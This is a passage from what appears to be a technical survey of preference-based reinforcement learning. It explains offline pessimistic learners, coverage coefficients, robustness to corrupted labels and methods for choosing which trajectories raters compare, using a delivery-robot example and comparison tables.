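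The pessimistic learner does better because it accounts for how little a single answer reveals about feature 1. The many comparisons of A and B give a precise estimate of the weight of feature 2, which equals the advantage of D over C. With enough data, the learner picks D even though D never appeared in a comparison. The coverage required depends on how the reward model links the options.

### The pessimistic algorithm

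Zhan and colleagues give an algorithm for the case where the learner knows neither the reward nor the dynamics:

1. Fit a reward model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Fit the dynamics by maximum likelihood to every logged move from one state to the next.
3. Keep every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a slack $\zeta$ of the best one, and do the same for the dynamics with a slack of their own.
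4. For each policy, find the kept reward and dynamics that give it the lowest value relative to a reference.
5. Deliver the policy whose lowest value is highest.

If $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{P}$ are the kept rewards and dynamics, and $J(\pi; r, P)$ is the expected return of a policy under one choice of each, the last two steps amount to

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R},\, P \in \mathcal{P}} \Big( J(\pi; r, P) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{ref}}\,[r(\tau)] \Big).$$

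Suppose the rater with $\beta = 5$ preferred the second route to the first in 88 of 100 comparisons, and the learner knows $\beta$. A slack of 2 keeps every reward function that scores the second route 0.28 to 0.53 higher than the first, whatever score it gives the third. If the second route crosses a drawbridge that was open on 95 of 100 logged trips, the same slack keeps opening probabilities as low as 89%. The slack has to be large enough for the true reward to remain in the set, and in the theory it is proportional to the logarithm of the size of the reward class.

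The formula subtracts a reference return because comparisons determine only differences in return. Suppose returns can lie anywhere between −2 and 2, and the robot can also stay at the depot for a known return of 0. Without a reference, the second route's return could be as low as −1.6 even if it is exactly 0.4 higher than the first's, so the pessimistic learner keeps the robot at the depot. With the first route as the reference, the learner chooses the second route, because it is 0.4 ahead under every reward that fits the comparisons, while staying at the depot could be 1.6 behind.

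The choice of reference matters just as much. If the reference were the third route, which nobody had tried, that route would have a relative value of exactly zero, while the other two could fall far below zero. The pessimistic learner would then choose the untried route. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution of logged trajectories as the reference. With high probability, the learned policy is then at least as good as the logged behaviour, which has an average return of 0.8 for the robot.

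Step 4 is hard to compute for a neural network because it searches over every reward function that fits the labels. Zhan and colleagues sketch a version for known dynamics that replaces the hard limit on the fit with a penalty on reward models that fit the labels badly. It trains the policy to raise its estimated lead over the reference, while training the reward model to lower that lead, subject to the penalty. Language-model training already penalizes a policy for moving away from a reference policy, and Zhu and colleagues point to this penalty as a substitute that takes less computation.

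### How much data the guarantees require

The guarantee of Zhan and colleagues uses a coverage coefficient that takes the reward class into account. Let $e(\tau)$ be the error of a candidate reward function on a trajectory. The coefficient is

$$C_r(\pi) = \max_{r} \; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[e(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{ref}}[e(\tau)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(\tau,\tau') \sim \text{data}}\big[(e(\tau) - e(\tau'))^2\big]}},$$

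or zero if this is negative. It compares how wrong a reward function can be about the target policy with how wrong it is about the logged pairs. With logged trajectories as the reference, it is never more than $\sqrt{C_{\text{tr}}}$.

$C_r$ can be finite even for the third route under an assumption about how the routes are related. Suppose a route's return is proportional to its share of smooth road, and the three shares are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All the logged pairs compare the first route with the second, and the first is the reference. Any error in the estimated value of smooth road then affects the third route's lead over the first twice as much as the second's, so $C_r$ is 2 for the third route and 1 for the second. The pessimistic learner now prefers the third route, whose lead is at least 0.57 under every reward the learner kept, and the learner's regret falls to zero. If the third route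 also has a toll gate that the model leaves out, the guarantee no longer applies.

With known dynamics and $n$ comparisons, the regret against a target policy is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, at most

$$c \cdot \frac{C_r}{m} \sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the reward class, and $m$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible differences in return. The bound holds for any target policy, including the best one that the data covers. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons, and so does keeping it unchanged when $C_r$ doubles. If the dynamics are unknown, the bound has a second error term, and controlling that term requires only per-step coverage.

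Zhu and colleagues had proved a similar bound for rewards that are linear in $d$ known features. It shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ too, with $d$ in place of $\log\mathcal{N}$. They also proved that for every method, there is a problem with coverage coefficient at most $\Lambda$ on which the method's regret is at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$. So no method can improve on the pessimistic learner's worst-case regret, except by factors that depend on the range of rewards.

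Those factors can be enormous. When two returns are far apart, comparing them gives little information about the exact size of the gap. The bound reflects this through $m$, which falls exponentially as the range of returns grows. For the robot, with $\beta = 5$ and returns between 0 and 2, the required number of comparisons includes a factor $1/m^2$ of about 19 million, yet 100 comparisons were enough to order the first two routes. The bounds show how the requirement changes with coverage, but they are not useful for deciding how many labels to buy.

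Comparing single actions instead of trajectories can avoid this exponential factor. Zhan and colleagues assume that the rater judges each action by its optimal advantage, which often varies much less than the return of a whole trajectory. If the best action is always ahead by a clear margin, the number of comparisons a greedy learner needs to get within $x$ of the best policy grows as $1/x$ instead of $1/x^2$. The data must include the states that the best policy visits, and the compared pairs must span the available actions. But the rater must also foresee the long-run outcome of every action, the difficulty that Wirth and colleagues raised.

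### Whether whole trajectories need coverage

Zhan and colleagues also prove what no learner can do. If the per-trajectory coefficient is at most $C$, the regret on the hardest problem is at least a constant times

$$\min\left\{C - 1,\ \sqrt{\frac{C-1}{n}}\right\},$$

which nearly matches their upper bound for large $n$. If only the per-step coefficient is at most $C$, the lower bound is a constant times $\min\{C-1, 1\}$, and it doesn't shrink at all as $n$ grows. This holds even when the true reward is a sum over steps.

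A small example shows how unlimited data can fail. The logs cover a trip with two junctions and come from two drivers, one who always turned left and then right, and one who always turned right and then left. A left turn is worth $x$ at the first junction and $y$ at the second, and right turns are worth nothing. The two logged trips have returns of $x$ and $y$, so comparing them reveals only $x - y$. If both values are 0.5, the best trip turns left twice, and if both are −0.5, it turns right twice. In both cases the rater picks each logged trip half the time, so any policy loses at least 0.5 in one of them. The per-step coefficient of the best trip is only 2, but its per-trajectory coefficient is infinite.

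*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the lower bound to mean that trajectory coverage is essential, and that learning offline from preferences is strictly harder than learning offline from rewards. A result from June 2026 shows that this conclusion is too broad. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove an upper bound for preferences that needs only per-step coverage. Leaving aside optimisation and approximation errors, its main term is

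$$K\, H^2 \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{st}}}{n}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $K$ depends on the comparison model.

Their main text does not discuss the earlier lower bound, but the two results make different assumptions about the logs. Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution over trajectories, while Ren and Xie assume that both trajectories in every pair come independently from one behaviour policy that depends only on the current state. A single driver who turned left or right at random would meet this condition. The logs would then include trips with two left turns and trips with two right turns, so comparisons would reveal $x$ and $y$ separately. The pooled logs of the two drivers violate the condition because the second turn depends on the first. Pooling is common enough that Yang and colleagues include data from several behaviour policies in their definition of the offline setting.

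Ren and Xie also assume that rewards add up over steps and that the learner's class of value functions is Bellman complete. This means that if any function in the class is used as the value of the next state, averaged over the dynamics and added to any candidate reward for the current step, the result is at least approximately in the class. Zhan and colleagues don't need Bellman completeness, but they need the true reward and dynamics to be in the learner's reward and dynamics classes.

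The coefficient $C_r$ already captures part of the difference. In the trip with ten junctions and random turns, if rewards add up over the turns, $C_r$ is $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.2, for the policy that always turns left. The worst case over all possible reward functions is $\sqrt{1{,}024} = 32$. The exponential penalty for trajectory feedback therefore appears when the reward class is unrestricted or when the logged choices depend on one another, and can be absent otherwise.

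The algorithm of Ren and Xie starts with a policy that chooses actions at random and updates it in rounds, which avoids a separate search over every policy. In each round, it first looks for a reward and a value function that fit the comparisons and the logged transitions but make the current policy look as poor as possible relative to the logged actions. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated values. Under the final policy, each episode follows a single policy drawn at random from these rounds.

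When each trajectory has a numerical score whose average is the true return, Ren and Xie prove that getting within $x$ of the best policy can take on the order of $H^4/x^2$ trajectories, even with good per-step coverage and deterministic dynamics. With a reward at every step, the known lower bound is $H^3/x^2$. Their preference bound keeps the same dependence on $H$ only if $K$ is held fixed. But $K$ depends on the comparison model over returns from 0 to $H$, where the logistic curve can become very flat, so long tasks may need many more trajectories than the bound's explicit dependence on $H$ suggests.

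The guarantee can also depend on the reward being a sum of per-step rewards. Suppose a trajectory is instead worth 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Ren and Xie show that a learner may then need exponentially many trajectories, even with a per-step coefficient of at most 2. With 20 steps, 262,144 trajectories labelled as successes or failures can still leave an expected regret of 1/8. Comparisons based on the same outcomes can't help, because they contain no more information than the outcomes.

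### When some labels are corrupted

All these bounds assume that the labels follow the preference model. Random flips at a known rate mostly raise the number of comparisons required, but a person who chooses which labels to change can do more damage. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) addresses this problem and builds on research into offline preferences and learning from corrupted data.

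Such corruption limits what more data can achieve. Suppose 88% of the recorded answers in the robot's logs are for the second route, but someone may have changed any 10% of the labels. The original share could then be anywhere from 78% to 98%, which corresponds to a gap in return between 0.25 and 0.78. A million labels would leave the same range if the recorded share were still 88% and any 10% could have been changed. A pessimistic learner can allow for this by keeping every reward that could fit the labels once 10% of them are changed, and here it still picks the second route.

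Poor coverage makes corruption more dangerous. Suppose the logs did include the third route, but only in one comparison out of twenty, always against the second. If the rater preferred the third route 88% of the time, changing 38% of those labels, or 1.9% of the whole dataset, would produce a tie. A guarantee for labels that an adversary may change must therefore include an error term that does not shrink with $n$ and that grows as more labels are corrupted or coverage gets worse.

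### Good scores from wrong rewards

In experiments, the labels can matter less than the theory suggests. Li, Misra and Kolobov (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with offline algorithms, using rewards that were either zero everywhere or the negative of the true rewards. On many benchmark datasets, the policies were still safe and performed well.

They explain this as a joint effect of pessimism and the way people collect data. A pessimistic learner has an incentive to stay within the logged data over the long term, which they call a survival instinct. If the logs are also narrow, few policies can do that, and those few may happen to be good. For example, if a hopping robot's logs end whenever it falls over, a fall leads to states with no data. A pessimistic learner avoids those states and keeps hopping, even if the reward is unrelated to hopping.

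The effect of wrong labels depends on what the logs contain. If the delivery robot's logs include both routes and the labels are all reversed, a pessimistic learner picks the first route and has a simple regret of 0.8. If the logs contain only trips along the second route, the learner takes that route whatever the labels are. Its return of 1.0 then reflects the skill of whoever drove the logged trips.

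Li and colleagues see a practical use for this, since designers could deliberately choose narrow data and steer the policy with an imperfect reward. But it's a serious problem for anyone comparing preference methods, because a method may score well because it learned from the comparisons, because the logs limited how badly the policy could behave, or both. Training the same algorithm on the same logs with shuffled, zero or reversed rewards would help separate these explanations.

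### Learning features before the labels arrive

The method of Yang and colleagues, whose tests on unusually noisy Adroit labels came up earlier, uses the unlabelled logs to reduce what the comparisons have to determine. It starts from the successor measure, which gives the expected number of future visits to each state and action, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying these visits by the rewards and adding them up gives the value of an action. Two networks, $F$ and $B$, approximate the successor measure as a product:

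$$M(s, a; s', a') \approx F(s, a, z)^\top B(s', a').$$

The vector $z$ specifies a task, and training on the logs without rewards produces a policy for each $z$. If the reward $r$ were known, $z$ would be the average of $B(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over the data.

Comparisons can supply $z$ instead. Let $b(\tau)$ be the average of $B$ over a clip. If the reward is linear in $B$ and the components of $B$ are uncorrelated and have the same scale, the preference loss becomes

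$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(z^\top [\,b(\tau^+) - b(\tau^-)\,]\big)\Big].$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with features learned from unlabelled data. It is convex in $z$, which typically has a few hundred components, so finding $z$ is much easier than training a new reward network. The comparisons are then reused to fine-tune $F$ and $B$ together with $z$, because the initial training used randomly drawn tasks that may have little in common with the one the rater has in mind.

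Yang and colleagues report that the method consistently beat existing offline preference methods and often needed far fewer labels, but the coverage problem remains. A hundred comparisons can constrain at most a hundred directions of $z$, so if $z$ has 300 components, at least 200 directions depend on something other than the labels. The method also keeps a single best-fitting $z$ instead of a set of plausible ones, so the guarantees for pessimistic learners do not apply to it. Its own guarantee depends on the comparisons covering the relevant features. If the unlabelled logs miss the third route, $F$ and $B$ have to extrapolate there, just as a reward model would.

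One of their experiments gives some evidence that the survival instinct doesn't explain the results. On two tasks where a simulated walker has to run or flip, they gave the same pretrained networks either the true reward or a reward model fitted to comparisons. The fitted rewards bunched around the middle of the range and led to substantially lower returns, so a poor reward did hurt performance on these tasks, at least for this learner. Since the survival instinct comes from pessimism, a stricter test would be to train the pessimistic methods they evaluated on the same logs with zero or reversed rewards.

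## Which trajectories should a rater be asked to compare next?

The offline guarantees assume a fixed set of comparisons. If a rater can answer new questions, the learner can choose pairs of trajectories that fill the gaps in the data. The best choice depends on what is still uncertain and whether the learner needs an accurate reward model or only a good policy.

### What makes a comparison informative

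Suppose the delivery robot may now try the third route. Its operator knows that the first two routes are worth 0.6 and 1.0 and thinks the third is equally likely to be worth 1.4 or 0.1. Comparing the third route with the second helps distinguish these possibilities, because a rater with $\beta = 5$ prefers the third 88% of the time if it is worth 1.4 and 1% if it is worth 0.1. Comparing two identical trips along the third route reveals nothing, because the rater picks each half the time whatever the route is worth, and more comparisons of the first two routes don't help either.

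Determining which of two equally likely values is right takes one bit of information. One answer comparing the third route with the second gives 0.68 bits on average, and one comparing it with the first gives 0.74. Comparing with the first route is therefore slightly more informative, but a trip along it earns 0.4 less than a trip along the second, so a learner that has to limit its cumulative regret would use the second.

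Learning the reward can also require different questions from finding the best policy. Suppose we add a muddy track worth anything from −3 to 0, which becomes the most uncertain part of the reward model. A learner designed to model the reward accurately would ask about the track first. But the track can't be better than the second route, so measuring its value can't change which route is best. Asking about it helps to find the best policy only if it shares features with the third route, such as a road surface.

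### Dueling posterior sampling

Posterior sampling explores without calculating the information in each question. In the version of Novoseller and colleagues, called dueling posterior sampling, the learner keeps two sets of beliefs. A Dirichlet distribution for each state and action describes the chances of each next state. It starts with a small imaginary count for every possible next state and adds one for each observed move. A Gaussian distribution describes the rewards, with one unknown number per state and action. Each episode has five steps:

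1. Draw one set of dynamics and rewards from these distributions, then draw another set independently.
2. For each draw, compute the policy that would be optimal if the draw were true, working backwards from the last step.
3. Run each of the two policies once.
4. Ask the rater which trajectory was better.
5. Update the dynamics with the observed moves and the rewards with the rater's answer.

The robot chooses each policy with the probability that it is the best, given current beliefs. Suppose the second route is known to be worth 1.0, and the belief about the third route's worth has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The third route then comes out best in 31% of draws, and the robot compares the two routes in 43% of episodes. The robot tries the third route because its worth is uncertain, which is the same reason the pessimistic offline learner avoided it.

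### How one label becomes a reward for each step

The rater judges whole trips, but planning requires a reward for each step. Novoseller and colleagues divide the credit by Bayesian linear regression. For comparison $i$, let $u_i$ list how many more times the second trajectory visited each state and action than the first. Let $y_i$ be $\tfrac12$ if the rater preferred the second trajectory and $-\tfrac12$ otherwise. The estimated rewards are

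$$\hat r = M^{-1} \sum_i y_i u_i, \qquad M = cI + \sum_i u_i u_i^\top,$$

where the constant $c \ge 1$ pulls the estimates towards zero. The algorithm then draws rewards from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\hat r$ and covariance $b^2 M^{-1}$, where $b$ is a factor that grows slowly with the amount of data.

Suppose every trip has two legs, the first by highway or lane and the second by bridge or tunnel. With $c = 1$, the rater first prefers the highway-bridge trip to the lane-tunnel trip. The learner's next query compares the highway-tunnel trip with the lane-bridge trip.

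| Answers so far | Highway | Lane | Bridge | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway–bridge beats lane–tunnel | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Then highway–tunnel beats lane–bridge | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Or lane–bridge beats highway–tunnel | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

We can't tell from one label which leg mattered, so the regression splits the credit equally. The second answer moves the credit to the highway if the highway trip wins again, or to the bridge if the bridge trip wins. Comparing the new pair also reduces uncertainty much more than repeating the first comparison. In units of $b^2$, the variance of the difference between highway and lane starts at 2 and falls to 1.2 after the first comparison. The new pair lowers it to 0.4, but a repeat lowers it only to 1.1.

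This regression assumes that the probability of preferring a trajectory rises linearly with its lead in return. The Bradley–Terry curve is nearly linear only when the two returns are close. For a rater with $\beta = 5$ and a lead of 0.4, the line tangent to the curve at zero predicts a preference rate of 100%, while the true rate is 88%.

### What its regret guarantee covers

With $S$ states and $A$ actions, Novoseller and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the cumulative regret over $T$ steps, averaged over the prior, grows at the rate

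$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}.$$

The proof divides the squared expected loss of one policy in an episode by the information the episode provides about the best policy. If this ratio never exceeds $\Gamma$, the regret of that policy over $N$ episodes is at most $\sqrt{\Gamma N E}$, where $E$ is the initial uncertainty about which policy is best. There are at most $A^{SH}$ deterministic policies for episodes of $H$ steps, so $E$ is at most $SH\log A$. The ratio eventually falls to $SA/2$ or below. With $T = NH$, this gives a regret bound of $S\sqrt{AT\log A/2}$ for one policy, and doubling it covers both policies.

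The guarantee is asymptotic, so it gives no number of episodes after which the rate applies. The bound on the ratio relies on both the learned dynamics and the opposing policy having converged. If the dynamics were known and the opposing policy came from a fixed distribution, the bound on the learner's own policy would hold after any number of episodes.

In simulations, the algorithm clearly outperformed an older preference method that explores by taking random actions, and it was competitive with a version of posterior sampling that received the true reward at every step. In one task, RiverSwim, there is a small reward near the learner and a larger one further away. Most versions of the algorithm did better on this task with a slightly noisy rater than with a nearly perfect one, because consistent answers in favour of the small reward made it harder to leave. Versions that used more flexible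 Gaussian processes instead of linear regression often performed best, but the proof doesn't cover them.

### Why two plain draws become wasteful

Suppose the learner is 90% sure that one policy is best and gives another the remaining 10%. Two independent draws from this belief pick the same policy with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$. If the policies and dynamics are deterministic, the rater then sees two identical trajectories. The learner needs 5.6 episodes on average to get a pair from different policies, and about 50 once it is 99% sure.

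These repeats do little harm to cumulative regret, because the repeated policy is probably the best one, but they are wasteful when only the final policy matters. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (Russo, 2016) addresses a similar problem, in which a learner measures options one at a time to find the best. Its top-two sampling method draws from the posterior to choose a leader, then keeps drawing until a different option, the challenger, ranks first. The learner measures one of the two, chosen at random.

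With a rater, the learner can compare the leader with the challenger directly, so every question involves two different policies. Finding the challenger takes about 9 extra draws on average when the learner is 90% certain that the leader is best, and about 99 when it is 99% certain. Each draw requires solving another planning problem, which takes computing time but none of the rater's time.

Russo's pseudocode also adjusts how often the learner measures the leader. It uses the current estimates to find the division of measurements that would best rule out the alternative that is hardest to eliminate, then gives the leader its share under that division. *Top Two Algorithms Revisited* (Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues, 2022) extends the guarantees for finding the best option at a chosen confidence level from Gaussian measurements with known variances to any bounded measurements. It also shows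 that the leader can be the option with the best average so far. These results are for separate options with numerical measurements, so they don't automatically apply to policies that share states or to raters who only make comparisons.

Agnihotri and colleagues describe their 2026 algorithm, which starts posterior sampling from offline comparisons, as top-two sampling. The name can mislead because the pseudocode takes two plain draws from the posterior and never redraws when they agree.

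### Optimism with confidence sets

Another approach is to give every policy the benefit of the doubt until the data rule it out. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, assume that a trajectory's return is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. From the answers so far, their algorithm estimates the weights and a confidence set around them. A policy remains a candidate unless another policy is clearly better. From the set of candidates $\Pi_t$, the algorithm runs the two policies whose difference is most uncertain:

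$$(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \arg\max_{\pi,\,\pi' \in \Pi_t} \big\| \phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi') \big\|_{V_t^{-1}}.$$

Here $\phi(\pi)$ is the policy's average feature vector, and $V_t$ adds up the differences already tested, as $M$ did above. The norm is large for differences that earlier comparisons have barely tested. In the robot example, the first route and the muddy track drop out once the second route is clearly better, which leaves the second and third routes to compare.

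With known dynamics, the regret after $T$ episodes is at most about

$$\frac{d\sqrt{T}}{m},$$

leaving out logarithms and the scale of the features and weights. As in the offline bounds, $m$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve. The theorem has no dependence on the number of states, although the paper's abstract states the rate with an extra factor of $SH$. If the dynamics are unknown, the bound gains terms that grow with the numbers of states and actions. Unlike the rate for dueling posterior sampling, both bounds hold at finite $T$ with high probability.

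The pair is hard to compute because the algorithm has to check each candidate against every other policy. A task with ten states, two actions and ten steps has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and step. Pacchiano and colleagues also allow policies that depend on the whole history, and there are far more of those.

Ordinary planning avoids such a list by working backwards, which is possible because the rewards add up over steps. The norm in the formula above does not split into a sum over steps. A left turn's contribution to it depends on the other turns in the trip, so working backwards fails. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, describe methods of this kind as intractable even for problems with finitely many states.

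### Random noise instead of a search

Wu and Sun replace the search with random noise. Their first algorithm, PR-LSVI, adds Gaussian noise to the estimated reward weights and the estimated value of future steps, then plans as if these noisy estimates were correct. The noise sometimes makes a policy whose value is uncertain look best, so the learner tries it. Since the noisy reward is still a sum over steps, ordinary planning works, and the running time is polynomial under the usual Bradley–Terry model. The guarantee requires the reward and the dynamics to be linear in known features.

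In each episode, the algorithm runs the new policy and the one from the episode before. Wu and Sun contrast this with drawing both trajectories from the same policy, as Christiano and colleagues did, which produces increasingly similar pairs as the policy settles. Pairing consecutive policies doesn't fully solve the problem. If the learner draws both policies from nearly the same 90–10 belief, they are still identical about 82% of the time.

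A second rule protects the rater from these repeats. The learner draws two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ from its current beliefs and asks for a comparison only if their average disagreement about the pair exceeds a threshold $q$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\big[r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_2)\big] - \big[r'(\tau_1) - r'(\tau_2)\big]\Big| > q.$$

If the two trajectories are identical, the left side is zero, so the learner wastes an episode but doesn't ask the rater to compare them. The rule also skips pairs whose difference in return is already well known.

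A higher threshold reduces the number of questions but increases regret. If the threshold is $q = T^{-b}$ with $b$ at most one half, regret grows as $T^{1-b}$ and the number of questions as $T^{2b}$. For 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants, $b = 1/2$ gives a regret of 100 with 10,000 questions, and $b = 1/4$ gives a regret of 1,000 with 100 questions. Wu and Sun cite an earlier lower bound showing that no algorithm can achieve a better trade-off in $T$.

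The regret bound is too large to be informative for any run of realistic length, although the algorithm is practical to run. One term in the bound is $d^{17/2}H^{11/2}$ times a factor greater than 1. With ten features and ten steps, this term exceeds $10^{14}$, while the two policies' combined regret is at most 20 per episode.

Wu and Sun's other algorithm, PbTS, uses posterior sampling to handle more general rewards and dynamics. Its bound on regret averaged over the prior grows as $\sqrt{T}$ when $q$ is small enough. The bound holds at finite $T$, which Novoseller and colleagues did not show. It also grows with the model's eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest series of observations in which each can still be a surprise given the earlier ones. But the proof assumes exact draws from the posterior, which people usually approximate for neural networks by training several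 models on resampled data.

Asking after every episode also makes the learner wait for the rater. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) combines random exploration with questions asked in batches. Its algorithm collects many pairs of trajectories and uses experimental design to select a batch of the most informative ones, which several raters can compare at once. The paper proves bounds on cumulative regret and on the quality of the last policy, assuming a good solver for ordinary reinforcement learning. In its experiments, the method was competitive with learning from numerical rewards and needed few comparisons.

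### One reference trajectory for every question

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, leave exploration to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm and supply the rewards it expects. Their interface first runs a random policy once to get a reference trajectory $\tau_0$. When the algorithm needs the return of a new trajectory, the interface checks whether all the reward functions that fit the earlier answers roughly agree on the difference between that return and the return of $\tau_0$. If they do, it reports that difference. Otherwise, a rater compares the new trajectory with $\tau_0$ several times, and the interface estimates the difference from the share of comparisons the new trajectory wins.

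The combined method needs no more episodes than the ordinary algorithm, as long as that algorithm tolerates reward errors of some size $g$. The number of comparisons is at most about

$$\frac{d^2}{m^2 g^2},$$

where $d$ is now the eluder dimension of the reward class. It does not grow with the number of episodes except through the accuracy required. Asking about every trajectory, by contrast, would make the rater's work grow with the length of training.

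The method requires a known preference curve that never becomes flat. Wang and colleagues prove that if the curve is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to determine, even when only two curves are possible. It can also be impossible to determine when the rater never errs, because the rater's answers then reveal only the order of the returns.

A random reference can also be a poor basis for comparison, because good trajectories beat it almost every time. With $\beta = 5$, it takes about six times as many answers to measure the third route's lead over the first as to measure its lead over the second with the same precision. The repeated answers must also be independent, and answers from a single person rarely are.

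### Collecting every trajectory before the first question

The learner can also collect all its trajectories before raters label any. REGIME, the algorithm in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023), first explores without rewards to learn the dynamics. It then plans a list of policy pairs, each time adding the pair whose difference in features is least covered by the pairs already listed, and runs them all. After raters label the resulting trajectories, the algorithm fits a reward model to the labels and picks the best policy under the learned dynamics.

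The robot example shows how the list grows. Suppose each route is one feature and the initial matrix is the identity. A pair's uncertainty score is the square of the norm used above, so every pair starts at 2. Adding the pair of the first and second routes to the list lowers its score to 0.67, while the two pairs with the third route fall to 1.67. The next entries are therefore the third route against the first, then the third against the second, and then the cycle repeats.

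The number of comparisons needed for a final shortfall of at most $x$ grows as $d^2/x^2$ and doesn't depend on the number of states. Raters can work in parallel, and the same trajectories can be reused for several tasks with different rewards. But the list of comparisons can't be changed in response to the labels. Even if the first few labels showed that the first route was poor, two thirds of the comparisons would still include it. Wu and Sun point out that choosing each pair also requires the same kind of search over policies that made optimism hard to compute.

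### Choosing questions without new trips

In intensive care, nobody can try an untested treatment to see which outcome a doctor prefers. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) studies this case, in which the learner has logs and a rater but no access to the environment. The existing method, OPRL, has the rater compare pairs of logged trajectories. It picks the pairs at random or by uncertainty sampling, which selects the pair for which plausible reward models differ most in their predictions of the rater's answer.

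Pace and colleagues propose Sim-OPRL, which has raters compare simulated trajectories instead. It learns the dynamics from the logs and trains several reward models on the raters' answers so far. For each reward model, it computes the best policy in the simulation, with a penalty for entering states where the dynamics are uncertain. It then simulates these policies and has raters compare the pair of trajectories on which the reward models disagree most. The method is therefore pessimistic about the dynamics and optimistic about the reward. Raters don't have to compare policies that wouldn't be best under any plausible reward.

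Both methods finish with a pessimistic policy, and the bounds on its shortfall after $n$ comparisons differ in one term:

$$\text{OPRL:}\quad e_{\text{dyn}} + \frac{2\alpha C_R}{m}\sqrt{\frac{c\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \text{Sim-OPRL:}\quad e_{\text{dyn}} + \frac{2}{m}\sqrt{\frac{c\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The error $e_{\text{dyn}}$ comes from the learned dynamics and shrinks only with more or better logs. As before, $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class and $c$ is a constant. $C_R$ measures how well the logged comparisons cover the best policy. The factor $\alpha$ is 1 for random pairs and at most 1 for uncertainty sampling, but the theorem doesn't show how far below 1 it falls. Sim-OPRL removes $C_R$ because it can ask raters about the policies that matter even if no logged trajectory followed them from start to finish.

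Simulation helps with the two drivers from the previous section, whose logged trips could never reveal whether two left turns were better. Their logs contain a left turn at each junction, so a simulator can combine the two turns in one trip. A rater with $\beta = 5$ prefers this simulated trip to either logged trip 92% of the time if each left turn is worth 0.5, and 8% of the time if each is worth −0.5. For the delivery robot's third route, simulation helps only if that route's roads appear in other logged trips, since otherwise the learned dynamics are a guess.

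The table shows how many comparisons each method needed to come within 20 points of the best return, on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures are averages over six runs with 95% confidence intervals. Only the online method can run policies in the real environment, which gives it an advantage.

| Task | OPRL, uncertainty sampling | Sim-OPRL | Online method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, a small test problem | 30 ± 4 | 4 ± 2 | 4 ± 2 |
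| Gridworld | 66 ± 7 | 49 ± 7 | 32 ± 4 |
| Four-room maze | 53 ± 5 | 41 ± 5 | 25 ± 3 |
| Running cheetah, random logs | 71 ± 8 | 50 ± 10 | 36 ± 3 |
| Simulated sepsis patients | 642 ± 72 | 225 ± 46 | 75 ± 11 |

Simulation reduced the number of comparisons by 23% to 30% on the gridworld, maze and cheetah tasks and by 65% on the sepsis task. On the first three, uncertainty sampling was already a large improvement over random pairs, which took 105, 92 and 108 comparisons respectively. Uncertainty sampling hardly helped on the star problem, since random pairs took only 32 comparisons.

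Better logs also reduce the number of comparisons needed. For a target shortfall $x$, that number grows as $1/(x - e_{\text{dyn}})^2$, so lowering the dynamics error $e_{\text{dyn}}$ from 15 to 10 points cuts it to a quarter for a 20-point target. In the star problem experiments, larger logs did reduce the number of comparisons. Logs from better policies usually helped too, but logs from a perfect policy made the reward harder to learn because the trajectories were too similar.

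Wang and colleagues ask raters to compare only real trajectories, because people may find artificial ones hard to judge. Pace and colleagues see a use for simulated trajectories in hospitals, where doctors could judge them without access to real patient records. If a simulation is wrong but understandable, the doctor's answer can still be a valid judgement of the case shown, but the learner has used a question on a case that may never happen.

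### How the guarantees compare

All these guarantees assume that raters' answers depend on the true returns, so choosing better questions won't correct a rater who misunderstands the reward.

In the table, $T$ is the number of episodes, except for dueling posterior sampling, where it is the number of steps. $N_o$ is the number of logged steps, $C_T$ measures how well they cover the best policy's moves, and $x$ is the allowed shortfall of the final policy. The rates omit logarithmic factors and factors for the scale of the rewards and features.

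| Method | Main assumptions | Type of regret | Rate | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling posterior sampling (Novoseller and colleagues) | Finite states and actions; straight-line preference curve | Cumulative, averaged over the prior, only in the limit | $S\sqrt{AT}$ | Two planning problems per episode |
| Optimism (Pacchiano and colleagues) | Return linear in $d$ features; finite states | Cumulative, with high probability | $d\sqrt{T}/m$, plus terms for unknown dynamics | Intractable search over pairs of policies |
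| PR-LSVI (Wu and Sun) | Reward and dynamics linear in known features | Cumulative, with high probability | $\sqrt{T}$ with up to $T$ questions; large constants | Polynomial time |
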